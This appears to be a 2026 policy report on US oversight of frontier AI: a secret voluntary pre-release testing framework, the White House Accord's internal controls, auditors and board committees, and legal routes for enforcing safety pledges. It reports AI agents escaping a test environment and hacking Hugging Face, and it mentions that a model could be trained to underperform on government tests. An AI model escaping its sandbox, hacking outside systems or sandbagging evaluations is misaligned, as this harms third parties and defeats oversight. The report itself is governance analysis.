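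### GPT-5.6 and the months before the framework

The administration began to influence releases before it had a framework. On 25 June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that, without a formal process, each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed.

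OpenAI agreed, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the limited preview was "at their request". But it also said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

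The official was right about the executive order as a matter of law, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But the request came less than two weeks after the export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm the company.

### The August 2026 framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The official gave no immediate details of the metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

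The next day the White House briefed companies on the final version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and smaller companies among those present. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document, so even companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory. The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework.

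The order classifies the hacking tests and their threshold, but not the framework. The White House official answered that a document being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that several basic questions were still unanswered.

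| Question | What people briefed on the framework reported | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a national-security risk |
| Which version should a developer submit? | One as close as possible to the public release | How a developer should begin the process |
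| How will the government protect it? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees the limits cover |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which officials have access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | No list | Whether foreign governments can qualify |
| Must companies report incidents publicly? | The framework has no process for it | Whether one will follow |

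The reported definition does not match the order, which covers models only for their cyber capability. The framework's wording appears to extend to other national-security risks. Unlike the order, it excludes all open (or open-weight) models, meaning those whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

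Asking for nearly finished models lets the government test roughly what the public will get. However, it leaves little time to correct a serious problem, and it misses harm that a model causes during development. Such harm had just occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved an unreleased model, so a review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

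The limit on employees' access could help with this if it covers the developer's own staff, as Nolan (2026) reads it in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Staff would then have restricted use of the model during the review, and the framework would briefly control how companies use unreleased models internally, which many earlier proposals overlooked. But the limit might cover only government employees.

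OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that says it has taken part since August. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the framework was not yet complete. In June Anthropic promised early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards and staff to help the testers. It has also promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

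### How GPT-6 Astra passed through the process

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of how the process can work and where a developer could withdraw from it. The dates come from news reports and OpenAI's publications, including *Path to Astra* (2026).

- Late July 2026: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visits the White House to discuss the planned tests and the company's upcoming models. OpenAI could have declined to discuss models it had not released.
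- 4 August: OpenAI attends the briefing on the framework. It could have decided not to take part.
- August: OpenAI delays parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthens the safeguards. It does this under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that it can change.
- 1 September: OpenAI announces that Astra is its first model to reach the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limits the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Under the order it could have refused any advice from officials about who should be in such a group.
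- 2 September: Altman confirms that the administration has reviewed Astra. OpenAI could have refused to provide the model, or provided it for only a few days.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. If officials had objected, it could have gone ahead under the order anyway.

In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman calls the review a "productive process" and stresses that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." He does not say how long it lasted, which agencies took part or what the results were. OpenAI assigned the "Critical" rating itself, so the rating does not show whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model.

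OpenAI also made the decision to release Astra. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from an internal safety group. The card includes results from tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a private security lab. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No comparable results are available from the government's review, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found something that OpenAI and Irregular missed, or whether the review affected the release.

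Leading developers sometimes refuse government tests. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had previously worked with the institute. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the decision caused concern within the British government. Under the American process, officials would be in much the same position if a developer refused.

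### Complaints from smaller and open-source developers

Only the companies at the briefings, mainly large ones, know most of the framework's details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that groups on both the left and the right want the White House to publish the framework. Before the meeting, Semafor pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. A start-up that does not know what the review involves will have difficulty preparing a model for it.

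Smaller developers also worry about how customers will interpret these reviews. Nolan found that some open-source developers fear a customer such as a bank may assume that a closed model the government has reviewed is safer than an open one it has not. Nolan also found that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model for review. A review with no public result is a poor guide to safety, but customers might still treat it as an endorsement.

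On the other hand, companies outside the framework avoid the cost and delay of a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. The White House also says it is talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about exclusion, because a small company could decide for itself whether to apply if the procedures were published.

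Leaving out open models also limits what the framework can do for security. Nolan notes that the models that most worry Washington include open-weight releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was never going to be the right tool for those models. Another source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. Including open models would not have changed this, because Chinese companies could have declined to take part.

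### The gaps that Congress's researchers found

The Congressional Research Service analysed the order in July, before the framework was complete. It found several gaps:

- The order does not define a covered frontier model.
- Major developers could decline to take part.
- Criteria that are too narrow could leave out risky models.
- The review period may be too short to find the risks.
- The order provides no new money. The Treasury, for example, has to run a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, but it did not specifically request funds for one in its 2027 budget.
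- The order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests, and what resources they would need.

The researchers also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many frontier models would be an attractive target for hackers. The August framework's secure storage and access logs address this risk, at least on paper. Developers that take part may have to answer more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and what their own testers found.

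The framework did little to close the first gap, since people who attended the briefings still could not say what its main terms meant. It also probably did not solve the funding problem, because only Congress can appropriate money.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists, also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved, and they do not depend on AI developers for funding. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

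### The administration's case for the design

The administration mainly argues that cooperation can improve security without slowing American companies. The order attributes the country's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to the government's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It presents the government as a partner that helps companies and infrastructure operators defend themselves. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, welcomed the framework in advance as a possible step towards a clear national process with defined criteria and timelines. The public has not seen the criteria or the timelines.

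A voluntary process is also quicker to set up. The agencies had a framework two months after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI's most capable model went through a government review the following month. Passing a statute would almost certainly have taken longer. The administration can also revise the tests as models improve, which matters because a fixed threshold can soon go out of date.

The NSA has good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government considers most serious. These reasons do not apply to much of the framework. The government could publish the procedure for requesting a review and the rules on storing a model without revealing any test questions.

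The design has critics on both sides. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, saw an emerging "de facto licensing regime". Both concerns could be valid, because a process with no published rules can be too weak to stop a determined company and still give officials considerable informal influence over one that wants to stay on good terms with them.

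Like any executive order, Executive Order 14409 lasts only as long as the sitting president supports it. CAISI's agreements with developers could outlast it if a new administration and the developers wanted to continue them, as the 2024 agreements outlasted Executive Order 14110.

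## The White House Accord and earlier company pledges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short statement that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to run internal safety controls and to have staff, outside auditors and board members check them. The Accord is a public pledge that is not backed by a statute. President Biden obtained a longer list of pledges from the industry in 2023.

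### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to start on the commitments immediately, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in 2024.

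The companies made eight promises:

- to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- to develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made a piece of content
- to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and suitable uses
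- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to build AI that helps with major problems, such as disease and climate change

In the September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without red-teaming it, even if that model was dangerous.

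The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such rules for frontier models, so the commitments still apply by their own terms. But the White House did not set up a body to check whether the companies kept them, and researchers who later scored the companies' public records found that some had done far more than others.

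### Who signed the Accord

The six company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed the document and posted it on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it has two pages, one of them for signatures. The White House's later announcements list SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI itself.

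The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both had joined the first group in 2023. No Chinese developer signed it, so the Accord, like the August testing framework, does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials in Washington.

Before the signing, some of the companies' leaders had warned that the industry should slow down or risk losing control of its models, but the Accord contains no promise to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

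### Internal controls

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text of the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then describes four layers of controls and audits.

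In the first layer, each company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

This covers more kinds of risk than the government testing under Executive Order 14409 and starts earlier. Monitoring during training could catch an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which a review shortly before release would miss.

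Each company chooses its own controls and the staff who run them, and those staff report to a committee of the board. The Accord does not define a frontier model or set a level of danger at which a company must act. Suppose a company's monitoring shows that a half-trained model can help design a pathogen. The company has promised to fix any "issues", but it could decide whether that means stopping the training, adding a filter before release or doing something else.

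### The internal team

In the second layer, each company agrees to "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work as intended and someone fixes any problems. Banks similarly have one group of employees manage a risk and another check how well the first does it, because people are often poor judges of their own work.

Management appoints the team, which reports to the board committee. The text does not bar people who run the controls from serving on the team. It also does not define "empower," leaving open whether the team would have real power, such as the ability to delay a release, or could only write memos, which might achieve little.

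The difference matters because executives do not always heed safety warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The external auditor

In the third layer, each company agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and reports to the board committee. The text does not specify who inside the company should choose the auditor.

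The Accord leaves much open compared with the rules for financial audits. Congress tightened the rules for auditors of listed companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

| Question | Financial audit of a listed company | Safety audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The company, in whatever way it likes |
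| What standard does the auditor apply? | Published accounting and auditing standards | Whether the controls work "as intended" |
| What makes the auditor independent? | Legal limits on other work for the client, among other rules | Undefined |
| What can the auditor see? | The evidence needed to support an opinion; officers must not mislead the auditor | Undefined |
| Who gets the result? | Investors and the public | The board committee |
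| Who inspects the auditor? | A federal oversight board | Nobody |

The lack of a standard is probably the most serious gap, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company plans to review one in every thousand actions its AI agents take on its own computers. An auditor could truthfully report that this control works as intended, even if it would usually miss dangerous behaviour. The auditor would need an outside standard to conclude that the company should review more actions.

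An auditor's access matters almost as much, because an auditor who sees only written policies cannot tell whether staff follow them. To check a monitoring system properly, the auditor would probably need its logs, interviews with the people who run it, and a chance to test it on the company's unreleased models.

The words "or evaluator" add a further uncertainty. An evaluator usually tests what a model can do, whereas an auditor checks whether a company's procedures work. For example, the security lab Irregular measured how many hacking challenges GPT-6 Astra could solve. The result is useful, but it does not show whether OpenAI would notice if Astra began hacking someone without permission. The Accord calls for evidence that a company's procedures work, but a company might try to satisfy it with tests of what its model can do.

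In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that the Accord should have rules for auditors. He says a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His firm sells audits and could gain from such rules, but the argument is sound. If every signatory can choose its own auditor and keep the report private, an easy audit costs less and outsiders can't tell it from a rigorous one.

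### The board committee

In the fourth layer, each company designates an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This gives safety staff a way to bypass executives who might ignore a warning and raise it with directors, who have the authority to overrule those executives. But the text does not specify how often the committee must meet, what expertise its members need or whether the committee can block a release.

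It also does not define "independent". Stock exchanges define the term for listed companies, but their rules mainly concern a director's financial and family ties to the company and do not remove the influence of a controlling shareholder. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that oversees him.

Some companies may have to change very little. OpenAI's board, for instance, set up a safety and security committee in 2024, more than two years before the Accord.

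None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. Even if all four worked perfectly, each company's directors would know a lot about its safety problems, but officials, customers and rival developers would know only what the company chose to tell them.

### The clauses on meetings and future laws

The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards and good practice. They could use these meetings to fill many of the gaps, for example by agreeing on what an auditor must be able to see or how much of an AI agent's activity a company should review.

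The clause lets the companies decide how often to meet, whether to invite smaller developers or outside experts, and whether to publish what they agree on. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to.

According to Mascellino, the last clause says that codifying the measures in laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but that the companies commit to them regardless. A signatory therefore cannot use the absence of a law as an excuse for doing nothing. The clause neither obliges any company to support a bill nor specifies what would make codification sensible.

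The 2023 signatories had expected regulations to replace their promises, but the Accord treats a law only as a possibility, and its supporters disagree about whether one should follow. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg also described it as a start and that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

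### The task force

In early October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

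During Trump's first term, Clayton led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the audits of listed companies. The three vice chairs joined the administration in 2025: Emil Michael to run the Pentagon's research, Scott Kupor to run the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson to run the Federal Trade Commission.

The task force can invite executives to meetings, press them for dates and publicise their answers, but Congress did not create it or give it powers over AI companies. Members who run agencies keep their agencies' powers, and the Accord does not add to them.

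### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, the task force met the six companies and agreed on a schedule. The White House published it that evening on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
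| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board, which would review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others, since a company has only to "aim" to hold the meeting.

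The order of the deadlines is also odd. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. This could help if an experienced auditor advises on the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own advice, which the rules on financial audits try to prevent.

Stan points out that the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The board committee could therefore meet in January to review compliance before it has any external findings to discuss. The schedule also has no dates for fixing the problems that auditors find, publishing results or holding the regular meetings on standards. The technical controls will follow whatever timeline each company announces.

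On 6 December Stan still described hiring auditors as something the companies had agreed to do. The published commitment does not require a company to name its auditor, so the public may find it hard to tell which companies have met the first deadline.

### If a company misses a date

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the schedule carries no penalty for missing a deadline. If a signatory hired its auditor three weeks late, the task force could complain privately or publicly but could not fine the company. A member of the public could not use the Accord to make the company hire an auditor sooner. The company could also withdraw from the Accord.

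Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". At the press briefing after the signing, he said that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them". Duball notes that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about their promises.

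A company might still want to avoid angering the administration, which may be why OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Trump signed the Accord himself and compared it to "a constitution", so he may take a breach personally. However, this pressure depends on his continued interest and could fall harder on companies he dislikes.

### The case for the Accord

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. One reason for this preference is speed. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House AI task force's proposals. The six companies agreed to the four layers in a single day, and all are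 due to have auditors about three months later.

Critics can reply that hiring an auditor is quicker than completing an audit. The schedule sets no date for a finished audit, so a law that takes longer to enact but has a firm deadline might still produce results sooner.

The administration also argues that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters. "They're very complex." Developers do understand their own models better than anyone else, and people without that understanding could easily write detailed rules that target the wrong risks. But the Accord itself relies on outside auditors to examine the companies' controls, and CAISI tests frontier models before release. If outsiders can do this work at a company's invitation, complexity alone is a poor reason to think they could not do it under a law.

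The third reason is competition with China, which was also a reason AI companies objected to the compulsory tests in the draft order of May 2026. In the week of the signing, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and he has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

How much weight this deserves depends on the rule. A long mandatory review before release could delay a company by months. A requirement to show regulators an audit that the company has already promised to commission should delay it far less. Huang, whose company sells chips to much of the industry, said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, a carefully written safety law need not hold back American companies.

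The libertarian Cato Institute is more measured than Sacks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) sees the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation could have an advantage because nobody yet knows which controls work best. Six companies trying different methods may learn more than six following the same early rule, but only if they share what they learn, including their failures.

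### The case against it

Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, makes the most direct criticism, arguing in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord's text supports him, since each company selects its controls, writes its minimum standards, chooses its auditor and decides what that auditor will examine.

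Defenders can answer that the Accord does not leave everything to management. An external auditor has a reputation to protect, and shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. Zuckerberg also told reporters after the White House meeting that the Accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". These points are reasonable but depend on later decisions by the same companies. The January standards will be an early test. Wheeler's objection will be weaker if all six companies publish demanding, similar standards.

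Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks no pledge can solve the problem. In comments to NPR quoted by Duball, he called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the race between developers. He argues that the companies make the unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. Under the Accord, a company that spends an extra three months on safety still risks losing customers to a competitor that does not, and it receives no compensation.

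The Accord does not protect companies from liability, however. People harmed by an AI system can still sue, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. But Duball says liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. A published safety standard could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless, but the companies have not promised to publish one.

Microsoft did not sign the Accord and has since asked for stricter rules. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, recommends three kinds of checks: internal evaluation by developers, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. The first two resemble layers of the Accord. The third would be compulsory for the most advanced models before release, and governments would set the requirements, drawing on the industry's expertise.

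Microsoft has commercial reasons to want this. Its models are rarely the most capable available, so a rule for "frontier-defining models" would probably affect its competitors first. Even so, its proposal weakens the claim that the industry as a whole considers mandatory testing unworkable.

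## How a voluntary promise can be enforced

No statute sets a penalty for breaking the White House Accord, but a company that makes a safety promise is still subject to the laws on deceptive business practices, contracts, securities and negligence. The government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy its products or restricting who may use them, even if the company has broken no promise.

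### Deception under Section 5

A 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets out three elements of deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that conveys a message to consumers.
2. The message is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The message is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it.

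The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anybody lost money. It presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

Vague boasts usually fall outside the law because reasonable people don't rely on them. "We care deeply about safety," for example, would be very hard to prove false. But the FTC could check a factual claim, such as "An outside laboratory tests every model before release," against the company's records.

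The need for a specific statement has already come up in a dispute about AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement explaining that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed objectives, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, examined what the major providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for such cases. An FTC case about a safety promise would also depend on whether the company had made a specific statement.

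Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP thinks the FTC can enforce the promises companies made at the White House (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He is probably right about a signatory that falsely tells its customers it has kept the Accord. A case based on the Accord alone would be harder. The company could argue that it made its promise to the president and that few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committees. The FTC could answer that Trump published the text and that the promises concern safety.

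### Facebook's settlement and the limits on fines

In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises. Facebook had told users that it checked the security of apps that earned a badge under its "Verified Apps" programme, but one of the charges was that it had checked them no more carefully than any other app. This is close to an AI company claiming an audit that never happened.

Facebook settled without paying a fine. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

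Facebook paid only the second time because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. One exception is when a company knowingly does something that the FTC has already found deceptive in a contested case against someone else. Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it, and each violation may affect many people.

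The FTC also has difficulty getting refunds for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not allow it to recover consumers' money. The FTC can still seek refunds under another section of the FTC Act, but it normally has to win an administrative case first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

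A later commission can also cancel an order. Under President Biden, the FTC obtained one against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented because he thought the FTC should not penalise the maker of a general-purpose tool for what others might do with it. After he became chair, the FTC vacated the order.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

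### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. Press reports at the end of September named Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan's account of these reports, the FTC is looking at how the companies control AI agents and handle consumers' data, and at incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

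On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are subpoenas that help an agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) carries the agency's confirmation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and asks for:

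- documents about security incidents
- documents about safeguards
- marketing materials
- documents setting out the company's privacy policies

A company's marketing materials could be especially useful in a deception case, because the FTC could compare what the company told customers with what its staff wrote about the same safeguards.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety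 incidents*).

By early December the FTC had announced no charges against either company. The investigation shows that the agency is willing to use its existing powers on frontier developers, but it has not yet tested whether a safety pledge can support a deception case.

Ferguson opposes new AI laws for now and says agencies should first use the ones they have. But he compares an AI agent to a tool, and at an event in September he rejected the idea that a company could blame the tool for what the company had told it to do. He also helps lead the White House task force, so he has a role in both the Accord and the agency that could enforce it.

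Curi reports that in early October the task force announced an industry-wide "mandate" for companies to give notice of incidents and fix them immediately. The task force cannot fine a company that ignores the mandate, whereas a company that ignored the FTC's subpoena could end up in court.

### Contract claims

A public pledge is rarely a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. The same promise is easier to enforce if the company puts it in an agreement with a customer.

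Suppose a hospital's contract with an AI developer requires an outside audit of the developer's controls every year. If the developer skips the audit, the hospital can sue without showing that the developer lied or was careless. But it would have to prove its loss, which is difficult if nothing has gone wrong, and software contracts often cap the amount a customer can recover. A right to cancel the contract might be worth more to the hospital than a right to sue.

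Courts sometimes enforce a promise that isn't part of a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. A business that chose a supplier because of a specific written assurance might win such a case, but a consumer who had barely heard of the Accord almost certainly would not.

### Statements to investors

Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that a company made a false or misleading statement about something material. The investor must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that relying on the statement caused a loss. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones.

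The law is stricter about the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in the document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed documents for a proposed public offering on 1 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), so a false claim about safety in its registration statement could be expensive.

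Unlike the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can usually seek a fine for a first violation. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

### Negligence and industry practice

Negligence law can apply to a developer that has promised nothing. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure harmed them. To decide what was reasonable, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do.

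Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast after their crews missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held these owners liable because radios were cheap, reliable protection.

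By the same reasoning, the Accord could be used as evidence. If all six signatories hired demanding auditors, an injured person's lawyer could ask why a developer that never signed had not done the same. A court could also find that the whole industry had been careless if all six hired undemanding auditors.

A promise can also create a duty directly. A company that undertakes to protect other people may be liable if it does so carelessly and they are harmed because they relied on it.

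Causation is often the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove. Someone whose network an AI agent broke into would have to show that better controls would have prevented the attack. Courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. Even so, negligence may suit such cases better than the hacking laws do. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified to the Senate that those laws are not well equipped to extend liability to AI agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, and a developer may not have intended its agent to break into anything.

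### A false claim about an audit

Suppose a company that has signed the Accord states on its website, in its contracts and in its registration statement that an independent external auditor has confirmed its safety controls, although no audit has taken place. A few months later, one of its AI agents escapes from a test and damages the network of a delivery firm that has never been its customer.

| Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What they could win |
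|---|---|---|
| The FTC | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material | An order to stop making the claim, probably with years of outside assessments; refunds with difficulty; normally no fine at first |
| A state attorney general | Much the same, under state law | An order and, in many states, fines for a first violation |
| A business customer | Its contract promised or described an audit, none took place, and this caused a loss | Compensation, up to any cap in the contract |
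| An investor who bought shares in the offering | The registration statement contained a material falsehood | Compensation, usually for a fall in the share price |
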